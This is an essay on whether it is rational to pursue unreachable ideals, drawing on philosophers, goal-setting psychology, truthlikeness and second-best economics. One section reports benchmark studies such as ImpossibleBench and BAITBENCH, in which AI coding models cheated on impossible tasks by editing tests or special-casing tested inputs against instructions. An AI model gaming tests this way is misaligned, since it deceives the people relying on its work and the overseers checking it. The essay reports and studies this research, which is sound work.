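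But the rule can lead people to stop too early. Someone learning Japanese may be unable to hold a conversation after the first hundred hours, and if she judged each hour by what it added to her conversation, she would give up in the first week. She needs some idea of what she is working toward, and fluent speech can provide it even if she will never speak exactly like someone who grew up in Osaka. So Cíntora's point gives us a reason not to fix a lower target too soon, and ideals can help us look beyond the next step, but neither requires us to try to reach the ideal.

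Cíntora also defends goals that people can't describe clearly. Someone who can't define wisdom may still recognise foolishness, and can try to become wiser by being foolish less often. He compares this to Popper's view that scientists approach the truth by eliminating errors. The method works only if people also have a positive aim, because you could eliminate all your false beliefs by believing nothing, and a scientist could avoid every error by asserting only logical truths such as "Either it will rain tomorrow or it won't." As Olsson notes, scientists must therefore aim for informative theories as well as true ones, and the two aims can conflict because a more specific theory is often less likely to be true.

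### Lost causes

Nicholas Rescher went further than Cíntora and defended pursuing what he called lost causes. According to McConnell (1989), in *Review of Ethical Idealism, by Nicholas Rescher*, Rescher's examples include squaring the circle and a Quaker delegation's attempt to dissuade the Nazis from persecuting Jews. Squaring the circle has been proved impossible, whereas the Quakers had only overwhelming evidence that they would fail. Rescher gives two reasons why pursuing such a goal can be rational even for someone who knows that success is impossible.

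It may be rational to pursue an unreachable goal because people may achieve something else on the way. A commander may set out to win a hopeless battle because it will impress his superiors, and engineers who pursue a perfectly efficient engine may build better engines. McConnell objects that the commander isn't really trying to win. If he thinks the battle is hopeless, his actual goal is for his superiors to see him trying, which he can achieve. Similarly, some candidates for the American presidency may really want publicity for a minority's interests or a say in choosing the vice-presidential candidate.

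Rescher replies that many candidates do make every effort to win although they don't expect to. He claims that it makes no practical difference whether someone considers the chance of success minuscule or nil. But it can make a large difference. A one-in-ten-million chance of winning a $50 million lottery prize is worth $5 on average, while a ticket that has already lost is worth nothing. A candidate also has a reason to think about whom she would appoint to her cabinet if her chance is slim, but not if she has no chance.

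Rescher's other reason is that people sometimes achieve more if they aim at the impossible. His examples are an actor who tries to make every member of the audience feel anger and a police chief who tries to abolish corruption in his force. The chief doesn't expect to succeed, but Rescher thinks he will get the best result only by aiming at complete success. This is plausible, because if the chief announced that he would tolerate ten corrupt officers, every officer who took bribes could hope to be one of the ten.

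Edvardsson and Hansson support this in *When Is a Goal Rational?* (2005). They hold that a goal is rational if it helps people achieve it at least partly, and that being precise, evaluable, approachable and motivating contributes to this. Strength in one of these properties can make up for weakness in another. Olsson repeats their example of a sports team that could aim to win 12 of its 20 games by at least two goals, win another 3 by at least one, and never lose by more than one. The team could instead aim to beat every opponent decisively, which gives the players less guidance but is more likely to excite them. Whether such goals make people try harder is an empirical question.

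It isn't clear that someone who believes a goal is impossible can adopt it just because having it would be useful. The American philosopher Gregory Kavka described a similar difficulty in 1983. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. The money will be yours by morning, and you won't need to drink the toxin to keep it. Since you already know that you will have no reason to drink it, it is hard to see how you could intend to. Similarly, a police chief who believes corruption can't be abolished can't make himself intend to abolish it merely by reflecting that the intention would have good effects. He can instead decide to investigate every credible report, which he is able to do and which will have most of the same good effects.

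Cíntora defends the pursuit of unreachable goals by pointing out that many people admire those who pursue them, and that it would be strange to admire someone for being irrational. His examples include Socrates, who accepted a death sentence for the sake of an integrity that no human being fully achieves, and a Soviet dissident of the 1950s who struggled for political freedom. Cíntora concedes that this argument is not conclusive. We may admire someone's courage without thinking the plan was good, as we might with a climber who dies on a mountain. The dissident is also a poor counterexample to Laudan, since political freedom in the Soviet Union looked hopeless but did not conflict with logic or the laws of nature, and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991.

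Agassi (1974), in *On Pursuing the Unattainable*, is more cautious. He argues that attempting the impossible can be rational, but that not every impossible aim is reasonable. His example is the positivists' ideal of uniting science, and all of humanity, through reason. The positivists, who thought that knowledge should rest on observation and logic, considered this ideal obviously attainable. Agassi thinks it may well be impossible but is still very worthwhile. His position is sensible, but to apply it we need a way to tell which impossible aims are reasonable. Under the model, one possible test is what people gain if they get only part of the way.

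### Acting for what an act stands for

People can gain more than partial success from pursuing an unreachable goal. In *The Nature of Rationality* (1993), the American philosopher Robert Nozick argued that an act can have symbolic utility, or value that comes from what it expresses or represents. *Nozick's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that he thought a complete account of an act's value should include its symbolic utility as well as its expected results. Someone who protests alone outside an embassy may know that nobody inside will listen, but still value standing up for the prisoners.

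Cíntora counts Nozick among those who think it irrational to pursue an impossible goal, but argues that Nozick's idea of symbolic value supports the opposite view. If effort towards an ideal has symbolic value, it can be worth making even if it has no useful effect.

Symbolic utility that comes from making a genuine attempt can justify a gesture, but not a serious effort to get closer. Suppose again that all the practical value lies at *a* = 1, but that any effort of at least 0.5 counts as a genuine attempt and has a symbolic value of 3. The net value is then 2.5 for an effort of 0.5 and 2 for an effort of 1, so the best choice is the smallest effort that still counts as an attempt.

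The symbolic value might instead increase with the sacrifice. Cíntora's example is St Simeon Stylites, a fifth-century Syrian hermit who lived on a pillar for decades in search of salvation. Cíntora thinks that this life gave Simeon lasting self-respect and the esteem of his contemporaries, and that such emotions are part of a good life. He adds that they could arise only if everyone believed that Simeon was aiming at something beyond esteem. This answers McConnell's suggestion that such people are really pursuing the side effects, because Simeon would have lost them by pursuing them openly. But if every hardship adds to the value of the attempt, almost any waste of effort could count as rational, including a lifetime of trying to square the circle. Nozick's idea explains why people might value a hopeless act, but we still have to decide whether what the act stands for is worth the sacrifice.

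### Intending and being guided

McConnell finds it hard to see how anyone can pursue a goal they believe is unattainable. An example from the philosopher Michael Bratman separates two meanings of "pursue". In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) imagines an ambidextrous man who plays two video games at once, one with each hand. Each game rewards him for steering a missile into a target, but he knows he can't hit both targets, because the games are linked and shut down if both missiles are about to hit.

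He can reasonably try for both. Suppose he has a 30 per cent chance of hitting each target, whether or not he is also playing the other game. If he plays only one game, his chance of a reward is 30 per cent. If he plays both and the results are independent, his chance of being on course for exactly one target is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 42 per cent. The machines shut down 9 per cent of the time, but this risk is worth taking. Playing both would stop being worthwhile if his chance of hitting each target were above 50 per cent.

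Bratman argues that the man does not intend to hit target 1. We use intentions to plan and coordinate what we do, so a rational person's intentions should all be able to succeed together if that person's beliefs are true. The man believes he can't hit both targets, so he would be irrational if he intended to hit each one. He has the same attitude to both targets, and he isn't irrational, so he intends to hit neither. Perhaps he intends to try to hit each one, or to hit one of the two.

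Each target nevertheless guides what he does. He watches target 1 and adjusts his left hand when the missile drifts away from it. If he hits the target, he does so intentionally, and he stops trying when he sees the hit. So an outcome can guide someone's actions in detail even if they don't intend it.

A person can intend to do something while doubting that they will succeed. According to the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, many philosophers think that intending something requires meeting some condition on belief, but Bratman denies that it requires believing one will succeed. A man may intend to stop at a bookshop on his way home although he knows he tends to forget such things once he is on his bicycle. If he believed he would definitely not stop, Bratman thinks he might still be able to intend to, but he would normally be irrational to do so.

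This standard seems too strict for someone with many separate tasks. A proofreader may intend to correct each of the 10,000 lines in a book while almost certain she will miss a misprint somewhere. If she is right, her intentions can't all succeed, but it is hard to say which she should give up. Correcting one line doesn't stop her from correcting the next, whereas in the video games hitting one target prevents the man from hitting the other.

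Bratman's player could hit either target, so the example doesn't settle whether it is rational to pursue a single goal that is impossible on its own. The person drawing a circle freehand has such a goal. She knows she can't draw a perfect circle, so by Bratman's standard it would be irrational for her to intend to draw one. But she can rationally intend to make her circle as round as she can in five minutes. She still uses the perfect circle as a guide, much as the player uses the target, by correcting her line wherever it strays from that shape. McConnell is therefore right if pursuing a goal means intending to reach it, but wrong if it means using the goal to correct what one does.

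The player stops when he sees that he has hit a target, but she will never see a perfect circle on the paper. She needs a separate reason to stop, such as the end of her five minutes or a circle round enough for a poster.

Someone who believes a goal is unreachable therefore cannot rationally intend to reach it, but she can still rationally be guided by it. The goal fails to guide her only when no correction would bring her closer to it. For example, someone who wants to be in both London and Leeds at noon cannot get closer to that goal by changing trains.

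## What do people and AI models do when set a target they cannot meet?

Rescher's police chief thinks he will get the best result by aiming at complete success. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people achieve more when they aim high, but few of them used goals that were strictly impossible.

### Hard goals and performance

In 1990 the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham reviewed nearly 400 studies of goal setting. According to *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004), this research firmly supports the claim that people do better with a specific, difficult goal, such as selling 50 magazine subscriptions, than when told to do their best. The effect appears in tasks as different as solving anagrams, doing sit-ups and welding.

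Locke and Latham found that performance rises with the difficulty of the goal until people reach the limits of their ability. Performance then levels off, and may fall if they stop caring about the goal. Someone who can do 40 sit-ups in a minute may manage 44 if her trainer asks for 45, but she won't do more than that if he asks for 200, and she may not bother to try. Specific goals also did not improve performance on certain complex tasks, where they may discourage people from experimenting.

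Many consultants recommend that companies set "stretch goals", which a firm cannot reach just by working a little harder. In *Stretch Goals and the Distribution of Organizational Performance*, Gary, Yang and colleagues (2017) tested this advice with a simulated airline. Each quarter, players decide how many aircraft to order, how many people to hire and what fares to charge. If they expand faster than they can train staff, service gets worse and passengers leave.

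In the first experiment, 134 managers played in teams, 39 of which produced usable results. Some teams were given a goal of $60 million in total profit over ten simulated years, which about half the players in pilot tests had reached. The others were given a goal of $315 million, which only the top tenth had reached. Every team played the ten years three times, and the researchers compared profits in the last round. In the second experiment, 59 students played alone and earned bonuses for meeting their goals.

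Of those given stretch goals, 19 per cent of the teams of managers and 13 per cent of the students met them or came very close. The students with stretch goals made $362 million on average, against $149 million for those with moderate goals, but a few very successful students pulled that average up. The medians were much closer, at $185 million and $138 million. Among the managers, the median team with a stretch goal made $6 million, against over $110 million for the median team with a moderate goal. None of these differences was statistically significant, so chance could easily have produced them. With so few players, the experiments could also have missed a real benefit from stretch goals.

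Stretch goals most clearly affected the spread of results. The standard deviation, which measures how far results typically lie from the average, was $527 million for students with stretch goals and $115 million for the other students. A stretch goal might therefore suit an investor who owns shares in fifty start-ups and needs one huge success, but not a family with all its savings in one firm.

Many players abandoned the stretch goal. Before the first round, the students in both groups rated their commitment about equally, at 5.4 and 5.8 on a scale from 0 to 10. Before the third, the ratings were 4.0 for the stretch goal and 6.1 for the moderate one. Gary and colleagues combined these ratings with past profits to estimate what the players were actually aiming for. The estimate for the stretch group was 47 per cent below the official goal, but still well above the estimate for the moderate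 group. An overambitious goal can therefore raise people's aims even after they abandon it, which gives Rescher some support, although the stretch goal didn't reliably raise profits.

### Claiming to have succeeded

People who miss a target can also pretend that they met it. In each of seven rounds, Schweitzer and colleagues gave 154 students seven letters and one minute to make words from them. They told some students to do their best and gave others a goal of nine words per round. Another group had the same goal and earned $2 for each round they met it. The goal was hard, and only about the top tenth in a pilot study had reached it.

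The students then checked their own work with a dictionary and reported, without giving their names, whether they had made nine valid words in each round. An extra round, with different letters for each student, let the researchers match every report to the right workbook.

Of the students told to do their best, 10.5 per cent falsely claimed nine words at least once, compared with 22.7 per cent of those with an unpaid goal and 30.2 per cent of those with a paid one. The difference between the paid and unpaid goals was not significant, which suggests that a goal can lead people to lie even without money. But the evidence for an effect of unpaid goals is weak. Only 10 of the 44 students with an unpaid goal lied, compared with 6 of the 57 told to do their best, and the difference was only just significant on a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction.

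Students were most likely to lie when they were one word short of the nine-word goal. In rounds where they had made exactly eight words, they claimed a ninth in 15 per cent of cases if they had been told to do their best, 34 per cent if they had an unpaid goal and 48 per cent if they had a paid one. Carelessness doesn't explain this pattern, because careless students would have understated their results as often as they overstated them. Students with a paid goal held the cash themselves and could have kept all of it, but only one took a dollar without claiming to have earned it. Schweitzer and colleagues think the false report made it easier to justify taking the money.

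Most students in every group never overstated their results, and the tasks were one-minute word puzzles. The researchers cite a more serious case at the American retailer Sears. In the early 1990s, Sears set difficult goals for service advisers in its car repair shops. California regulators found that the shops had performed unnecessary repairs 90 per cent of the time, and the company's chairman admitted that the goals had contributed.

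Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues (2009) argued in *Goals Gone Wild* that management scholars prescribe goals too freely and neglect such side effects. Locke and Latham accused them of relying on anecdotes. Ordóñez and colleagues replied in *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* that goal setting is like a strong medicine that can help but needs careful prescription and monitoring. The anecdotes do show little about how common the harm is, since nobody collects cases where sales goals led to honest sales. The word experiment is better evidence because it compared students with and without a goal.

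### Giving up

The psychologist Carsten Wrosch and his colleagues study people who let go of unattainable goals. *The interpersonal benefits of goal adjustment capacities* describes their distinction between goal disengagement, withdrawing effort and commitment from a goal, and goal reengagement, finding and pursuing another one. Disengagement may spare people repeated failure, and reengagement may give them something worthwhile to do instead.

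*A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes* (Riddell, Sedikides and colleagues, 2025) combined 235 studies of how people adjust their goals. People who disengaged more readily had slightly less anxiety, depression and other distress (a correlation of −0.12, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one), but they did not have significantly more life satisfaction or other forms of wellbeing. Reengagement had a stronger link with wellbeing, at 0.26. Reengagement accounts for only about 7 per cent of the differences in wellbeing between people, and disengagement for about 1 per cent of the differences in distress.

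Riddell and colleagues rate the evidence as low to moderate in quality. Only about 36 per cent of the studies followed people over time or ran experiments, so the causation behind many of the correlations could run the other way, with depression making it harder to let go of a goal. Some findings also conflict. *Individual differences in goal adjustment* reports that people who disengaged more readily had lower self-esteem and less positive emotion.

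People can give up a target without giving up the ideal behind it. A runner with a damaged knee may abandon the marathon and take up swimming because she still wants to be fit. Riddell and colleagues count both this kind of switch and settling for a reduced version of the original goal as reengagement.

However, Wrosch and others warn that people suffer if they keep working towards a goal they have mentally given up on. The warning need not apply to the person drawing a circle freehand, who is only trying to make it as round as she can. It fits better if she regards anything short of a perfect circle as failure.

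### Coding tasks with impossible tests

AI models that write computer programs often have to pass unit tests, which run the program on chosen inputs and compare its answers with the expected ones. A test of a program that doubles numbers might check that it turns 2 into 4. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two existing collections and changed the tests to contradict the instructions, for example by requiring that doubling 2 gives 5. The "one-off" tasks change a single expected answer, while the "conflicting" tasks keep the original test and add one that contradicts it.

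The researchers told the models to follow the task description, to stop and explain if a test was wrong, and not to alter the tests. An honest model would score zero, so every pass counts as cheating. The models typically cheated by changing the tests anyway or by writing code that treated the tested cases specially.

One collection consisted of 349 repairs to real software. OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated on 76 per cent of the one-off versions and 54 per cent of the conflicting ones. OpenAI's o3 cheated on 49 per cent of the conflicting versions, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on about 50 per cent. In the other collection, which had 103 self-contained programming problems, GPT-5 cheated on only 2.9 per cent of the one-off versions. More capable models generally cheated more, although two newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

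The exact percentages are less certain than they look. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reused the software repair tasks, left out 54 of 348 one-off tasks and 66 of 348 conflicting ones because the altered test files were broken. The eight models that Zhong and colleagues tested also date from 2025 or earlier, so their rates may not hold for newer models.

Stricter instructions greatly reduced cheating on the self-contained problems. When the researchers told GPT-5 and o3 only to implement the description and leave the tests alone, both cheated on more than 85 per cent of the conflicting versions. When the researchers also told them to stop if a test was faulty and not to write code just to pass it, the rates fell to 1 per cent for GPT-5 and 33 per cent for o3. Stricter wording helped less with the software repairs, where GPT-5's rate fell from 66 to 54 per cent.

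In the standard set-up, a model had to continue for a fixed number of turns and kept receiving notices that its work had failed. Zhong and colleagues then let the models end the session at once by requesting human help. With this option, GPT-5's cheating rate on the conflicting software repairs fell from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent. The original instructions had already told the models to stop, so the improvement probably came largely from letting them finish without passing. The option had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

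Researchers have since extended this work. *The Troy Moment* studies what leads AI agents to stop, ask for help or carry on when a task is impossible. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) describes 17 experiments on groups of agents, in which 20,111 agents from six models worked on problems from ImpossibleBench.

Models also cheat when they could meet the target honestly, so making every task possible would not end cheating. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) treats this as a separate question from what models do when no honest solution exists. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and 57.1 per cent of judgements classified the final solution as reward hacking, which means meeting the measured target in a way that defeats its purpose. A prompt that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only about 6 percentage points.

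The rate in BAITBENCH was lowest, at 16.3 per cent, for a task in which the data contained no pattern to learn. The agents often looked up the answers in that task too, but the judges had instructions to count this only if the final solution used them, so the lower rate does not show that impossible tasks make models more honest.

### Direction and reward

A standard gives direction if people compare their work with it to decide what to change. It is a rewarded target if they get something only by meeting it. A goal of solving anagrams at nine words a minute could be either. A student who wants to improve can count her words to see how she is doing, and she would only mislead herself by counting a word she didn't make. But if nine words earn $2 and eight earn nothing, a student with eight can gain $2 by falsely claiming a ninth. If the researchers had instead paid about 22 cents a word, the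 same lie would have gained her 22 cents.

Unreachable targets make the problem worse, because nobody can earn the reward honestly. If an art school gave a prize only for a perfect freehand circle, every winner would have either cheated or benefited from the judges' measurement error.

The reward need not be money. The students with an unpaid goal may have wanted the satisfaction of succeeding. For AI models, the reward may have come earlier, during training, when developers often reward coding models for writing programs that pass tests. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the models treat passing the tests as the way to maximise reward, even when instructed otherwise.

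*Reconceptualizing goal setting's dark side* (Welsh, Bush and colleagues, 2019) comes close to testing this distinction in people. It compared outcome goals, such as reaching a certain score, with learning goals, such as finding better ways to do the task. It found that learning goals reduced unethical behaviour without reducing performance, while outcome goals did more harm the harder they were. But people can reach a learning goal, so the study doesn't test an unattainable ideal.

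None of the people in these goal-setting experiments was pursuing something they knew to be impossible. Schweitzer and colleagues even told their students that nine words was a realistic goal. The researchers also set numerical targets for a short session, whereas people usually choose their own moral and intellectual ideals and may hold them for decades. People could be less tempted to cheat on an ideal such as perfect honesty, since nobody pays them $2 for meeting it. But cheating could also be easier, because they can't check their honesty as the students could check their words in a dictionary, and they can excuse a lie as tact.

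Holding an ideal for decades may cause problems of its own. *The dark side of consecutive high performance goals* suggests that pursuing one high goal after another uses up the self-control people need to behave ethically. If so, an ideal that always leaves more to do could be especially risky. But when 23 laboratories tried to reproduce the basic effect of depleted self-control in 2016, they found almost no sign of it.

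Rescher's police chief could still use the distinction by keeping a force without corruption as his ideal and promoting commanders who investigate credible reports, including reports about their own officers. If he instead promoted commanders only when their districts recorded no corruption, they could win promotion by not recording it.

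## Is coming closer to an ideal always an improvement?

People who defend unreachable ideals usually say that we can at least come closer to them. This defense helps only if we can tell which of two options is closer and the closer one is better. Philosophers have worked hardest on the first condition for the ideal of truth.

### Popper's definition

The Sun has eight planets. Someone who says there are nine is wrong, but seems much closer to the truth than someone who says there are nine billion. Karl Popper wanted to compare whole theories in the same way, because he thought that scientists usually replace one false theory with another. If all false theories were equally far from the truth, these replacements would not be progress. *In Defense of the Notion of Truthlikeness* (Johansson, 2016) quotes Popper's example, in which he wanted to be able to say that Einstein's theory of gravity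 is probably not true but is a better approximation to the truth than Newton's. Popper promised a clear account of what "closer" means, but not a criterion for recognising when one theory is closer.

Popper's definition, from around 1960, compares what theories imply. "There are nine planets" implies the true statement that there are more than three planets and the false statement that the number of planets is odd. Theory A is closer to the truth than theory B if it meets three conditions:

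- A implies every true statement that B implies.
- B implies every false statement that A implies.
- A implies some true statement that B doesn't, or B implies some false statement that A doesn't.

The definition works well for true theories. "There are between seven and nine planets" is closer to the truth than "There is at least one planet", because it implies everything the vaguer statement does and more. But in 1974 Pavel Tichý and David Miller independently proved that, by this definition, no false theory is closer to the truth than any other.

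An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Truthlikeness* gives a short version of the proof. Let A be "There are nine planets" and B be "There are nine billion planets".

1. A implies a true statement that B doesn't, for example *t*, "There are fewer than a hundred planets".
2. Since A is false, it also implies some false statement *f*. Here *f* can be "There are nine planets".
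3. A therefore implies "*t* and *f*", which is false because *f* is false. B doesn't imply it, because then B would imply *t*. So A implies a false statement that B doesn't, and A fails Popper's second condition.

The other half of the proof shows that A also cannot be closer to the truth than B by avoiding one of B's falsehoods while implying no extra truths.

4. B implies a false statement that A doesn't, for example *g*, "There are more than a million planets".
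5. Logicians count "if *f*, then *g*" as true whenever *f* is false, so this conditional is true. B implies it, because B implies *g*.
6. A doesn't imply the conditional. A implies *f*, so if it also implied "if *f*, then *g*", it would imply *g*. So B implies a true statement that A doesn't, and A fails Popper's first condition.

The same is true of false theories about any subject, not just planets. A false theory can't gain a true consequence without also gaining a false one, and it can't lose a false consequence without also losing a true one.

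Popper was tempted to save the idea by comparing only theories' true consequences, but this would let us bring any false theory closer to the truth by adding claims to it, however silly. "There are nine planets, and all of them are made of green cheese" would count as closer than "There are nine planets", because it implies more, including more truths. According to Mapping Ignorance's *Closer to the truth (2)* (2025), Popper eventually replied that nobody needs a precise definition of closeness to the truth. That is reasonable for obvious cases, such as nine planets versus nine billion, since people could see that an oak was taller than a rose bush long before anyone defined the metre, but it doesn't help when scientists disagree about which theory is closer.

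### Minnesotan weather

Tichý proposed instead to measure how much the world a theory describes resembles the actual one. Suppose the weather is hot, rainy and windy. A forecast of cold, rainy and windy weather has one mistake; cold, dry and windy has two; and cold, dry and still has three. The number of mistakes is the forecast's distance from the truth.

Miller objected that the number of mistakes depends on the words we use. We can call the weather "Minnesotan" if it is hot and rainy or cold and dry, and "Arizonan" if it is hot and windy or cold and still. Someone who knows whether it is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan can work out whether it is rainy and windy, so the two vocabularies seem to describe the same eight kinds of weather. The actual weather, which is hot, rainy and windy, is hot, Minnesotan and Arizonan in the new vocabulary.

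| Forecast | Mistakes | The same forecast in the new words | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold, rainy, windy | 1 | Cold, not Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 3 |
| Cold, dry, windy | 2 | Cold, Minnesotan, not Arizonan | 2 |
| Cold, dry, still | 3 | Cold, Minnesotan, Arizonan | 1 |

The best forecast in one vocabulary is the worst in the other. Logic alone gives us no reason to prefer our vocabulary, even if "Minnesotan" seems artificial to us because we define it in terms of "hot" and "rainy". Someone who grew up with the new words could define "rainy" in the same way, as weather that is either hot and Minnesotan or cold and not Minnesotan.

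The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truthlikeness* (2001) describes two replies that are still viable. One is that only some words pick out real divisions in nature, and that we should count mistakes only in those words. Scientists might identify them by investigating which features cause things. For example, rain makes the ground wet whether it is hot or cold, but Minnesotan weather makes it wet only when it is hot. The other reply is that the two vocabularies do not describe the same possibilities, because a possibility is partly defined by which other possibilities lie next to it. This removes the contradiction, but it has a serious drawback, because two groups of forecasters could then respond to the same evidence with forecasts that seem to be translations of each other, and one group would be close to the truth while the other was far from it.

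For practical purposes, we can choose which features to compare based on what we need. A farmer's crop might thrive in hot rain or cold dry weather, but rot in cold rain and shrivel in dry heat. She mainly wants to know whether the weather will be Minnesotan, so for her "cold, dry and still" is a better forecast than "cold, rainy and windy". This doesn't help Popper, who wanted to say that Einstein's theory was closer to the truth than Newton's, regardless of what anyone needed a theory for.

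### When learning a truth takes you further away

When a theory leaves several possibilities open, one way to measure how far it is from the truth is to average the distances of all the possibilities it allows. On this measure, someone can learn something true, reason correctly from it, and end up further from the truth. Suppose she believes that there are either 7 planets or 100. There are 8, so the errors are 1 and 92, which average 46.5. She then learns, correctly, that there are more than 7 planets and concludes that there are 100, which raises her error to 92.

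So people who keep adding truths to their beliefs can't assume they are making progress. They can still estimate how close they are to the truth. The philosopher Ilkka Niiniluoto proposed weighting each possible distance from it by its probability on the evidence and adding the results. For example, an astronomer studying another star might think there is a 60 per cent chance that it has eight planets, a 30 per cent chance of nine and a 10 per cent chance of ten. If she guesses eight, her expected error is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2, or 0.5. If she guesses nine, it is 0.6 × 1 + 0.1 × 1, or 0.7, so eight is the better guess.

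Someone who doesn't know the truth can still estimate how close a claim is to it by giving each possible answer a probability. An astronomer can do this for the number of planets because the possible numbers can be listed. This answers the argument that closeness is a useless notion because anyone who could measure the distance to the truth would already have it. The answer is weaker for a theory of the early universe, because nobody can list all the possible theories and the true one may not be among those given a probability.

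### Two virtues and one ideal

Even if we agree on which features matter, we may disagree about how to combine them. Suppose a translator wants a translation that is perfectly faithful to the original and perfectly natural in English. If we score each quality from 0 to 1, the ideal is (1, 1). Translation A is very literal and scores (0.95, 0.35). Translation B is mediocre in both respects and scores (0.60, 0.60).

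A falls short by 0.05 on one score and 0.65 on the other, while B falls short by 0.40 on both. If we add the shortfalls, A is closer to the ideal, with a total of 0.70 compared with 0.80 for B. But if we plot the scores on a graph and measure the straight-line distance to (1, 1), B is closer, because its distance is √(0.40² + 0.40²), or about 0.57, and A's is √(0.05² + 0.65²), or about 0.65.

Both measures belong to one family. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two shortfalls, the distance is

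(*d*₁^p + *d*₂^p)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the total shortfall, and when p is 2, it is the straight-line distance. As p increases, the larger shortfall counts for more, until almost nothing else matters. A is closer to the ideal when p is between 1 and about 1.37, and B is closer when p is higher. Choosing p means deciding how bad one serious fault is compared with several moderate ones. A scholar who will check the translation against the original may not mind clumsy English, while someone reading it on a train probably will, so they may rank A and B differently.

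Po-Lung Yu and Milan Zeleny developed compromise programming in the early 1970s as a method for making decisions with conflicting criteria. It deliberately uses an unreachable ideal. Analysts take the best score that any option gets on each criterion and combine these scores into an imaginary perfect option. They then choose a value of p, a parameter that determines how distance is measured, and recommend the real option closest to the perfect one. If the criteria conflict, nobody expects to find the perfect option, because its scores come from different options.

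This method makes the choice of p explicit, but adding an option you would never choose can change which of the others it recommends. Suppose you are choosing between two flats that you have marked out of ten for size and location. Flat A scores (9, 4) and flat B scores (6, 6). The best marks are 9 for size and 6 for location, so the ideal is (9, 6). By straight-line distance, A is 2 away from it and B is 3 away, so you should take A. Then an agent shows you flat C, which is tiny but on the best street in town, and scores (1, 10). The ideal moves to (9, 10). A is now 6 away, B is 5 away and C is 8 away, so you should take B.

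This wouldn't have happened if you had compared both flats with a fixed ideal of (10, 10). B would have been closer to it both before and after you saw C. A fixed ideal can be useful because it doesn't depend on what is available.

Theories of closeness to the truth face a similar conflict between two virtues, because a theory can be better by being more informative or by describing a world more like ours. The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that Zwart and Franssen (2007) applied Arrow's theorem, a result about voting, to this problem. They concluded that any apparent compromise between the two virtues actually keeps one and gives up the other. The entry objects that they defined both sides too narrowly, since their definitions exclude Popper's original account and one of Tichý's. A compromise may still be possible, but nobody has found one that everyone accepts.

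### Closer but worse

Even if we agree on a measure of closeness, the closer option isn't necessarily better. The best-known argument for this comes from economics. Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published it in 1956, encouraged by another economist, Harry Johnson (Gradoz 2025, *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best*).

Lipsey and Lancaster showed that if an economy cannot meet one of the conditions for perfect efficiency, the best available result generally requires departing from some of the others as well. Suppose a country's only cement company keeps its prices high and pays nothing for the air pollution from its kilns. A perfectly efficient economy would have neither problem. If the government breaks up the company but cannot do anything about the pollution, competition will lower the price, people will buy more cement, and the kilns will produce more smoke.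 The country will then meet one more of the conditions for efficiency, but its people may be worse off.

Kant's ideal of peace can serve as a numerical example. Two hostile neighbours would be best off if both abolished their armies. Suppose each situation has the following value to the people of both countries.

| | South keeps its army | South disarms |
|---|---|---|
| North keeps its army | 6 | 4 |
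| North disarms | 3 | 10 |

If we count the countries that have disarmed, one is closer to the ideal than none. But the outcome where only one disarms is worth 3 or 4, compared with 6 when neither does, because the country that still has an army may invade the other. Kant allowed for this when he let governments delay abolishing standing armies if haste would defeat the purpose.

We could avoid the problem by measuring closeness by value instead of by resemblance. Having no disarmed countries (4 points from the ideal) would then be closer than having one (6 or 7 points away). But "closer is better" would now be true by definition, and we couldn't use it to learn which option is better, because we would have to know how good each option was before we could say how close it came. Resemblance is easier to observe, but we need a separate reason to think that more resemblance means more value.

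The ideal can still be useful in this example. If governments considered changes by only one country at a time and accepted only improvements, they would stay at 6 forever. A government that has thought about the ideal has a reason to propose a treaty under which both countries disarm together. But that reason holds only if they can reach 10, or at least something better than 6. If the best possible treaty left some hidden weapons and was worth only 5, both countries should keep their armies, even though the treaty would make them look much more like two countries at peace.

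Economists disagree about how much the result should worry governments. *Welfare Economics and Second-Best Theory* explains that when two or more conditions fail, correcting one need not help and breaking another might. But it dismisses the theory as "filling imaginary economic boxes", alluding to an old complaint that economists invent categories but can't say which real industries belong in them. The complaint is partly fair. Nobody can measure the value of peace between two countries as exactly 6, and an official who wants to keep a bad rule can always say that removing it might have bad side effects.

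The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that when governments can achieve neither the ideal nor the second-best result, the best policy under quite general conditions is to meet the requirements of the ideal one at a time. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, rejects this and repeats that the effect of any one change depends on the situation. Lipsey's position seems safer as a general rule. Governments often know enough about their situation to predict, for example, that cheaper cement will mean more smoke, and they can act on that prediction without a theory that covers every possible case.

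*The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematics of the second-best result from its economic interpretation and applies it to the choice of moral and political principles. For example, a society where no employer discriminated wouldn't need a law requiring companies to record the sex of everyone they interviewed. If some employers do discriminate, however, the law may be the only way to catch them. Repealing it would bring the society closer to the ideal in that respect, but job applicants would be worse off.

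### Getting closer to consistent probabilities

Philosophers have proved that certain steps towards one ideal, coherence, are always improvements. People are coherent when their degrees of confidence obey the laws of probability. For example, if you are 70 per cent confident that it will rain tomorrow, you should be 30 per cent confident that it won't. This is easy with one question, but nobody can check thousands of opinions about elections, prices and the weather against one another, so human beings never achieve full coherence. Critics have therefore asked why they should care about it.

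Suppose someone is 0.7 confident that it will rain and 0.6 confident that it won't. These numbers add up to 1.3 instead of 1. We can measure her inaccuracy by scoring the true statement 1 and the false one 0, then adding the squares of her errors. If it rains, her inaccuracy is 0.3² + 0.6², or 0.45. If it doesn't, it is 0.7² + 0.4², or 0.65.

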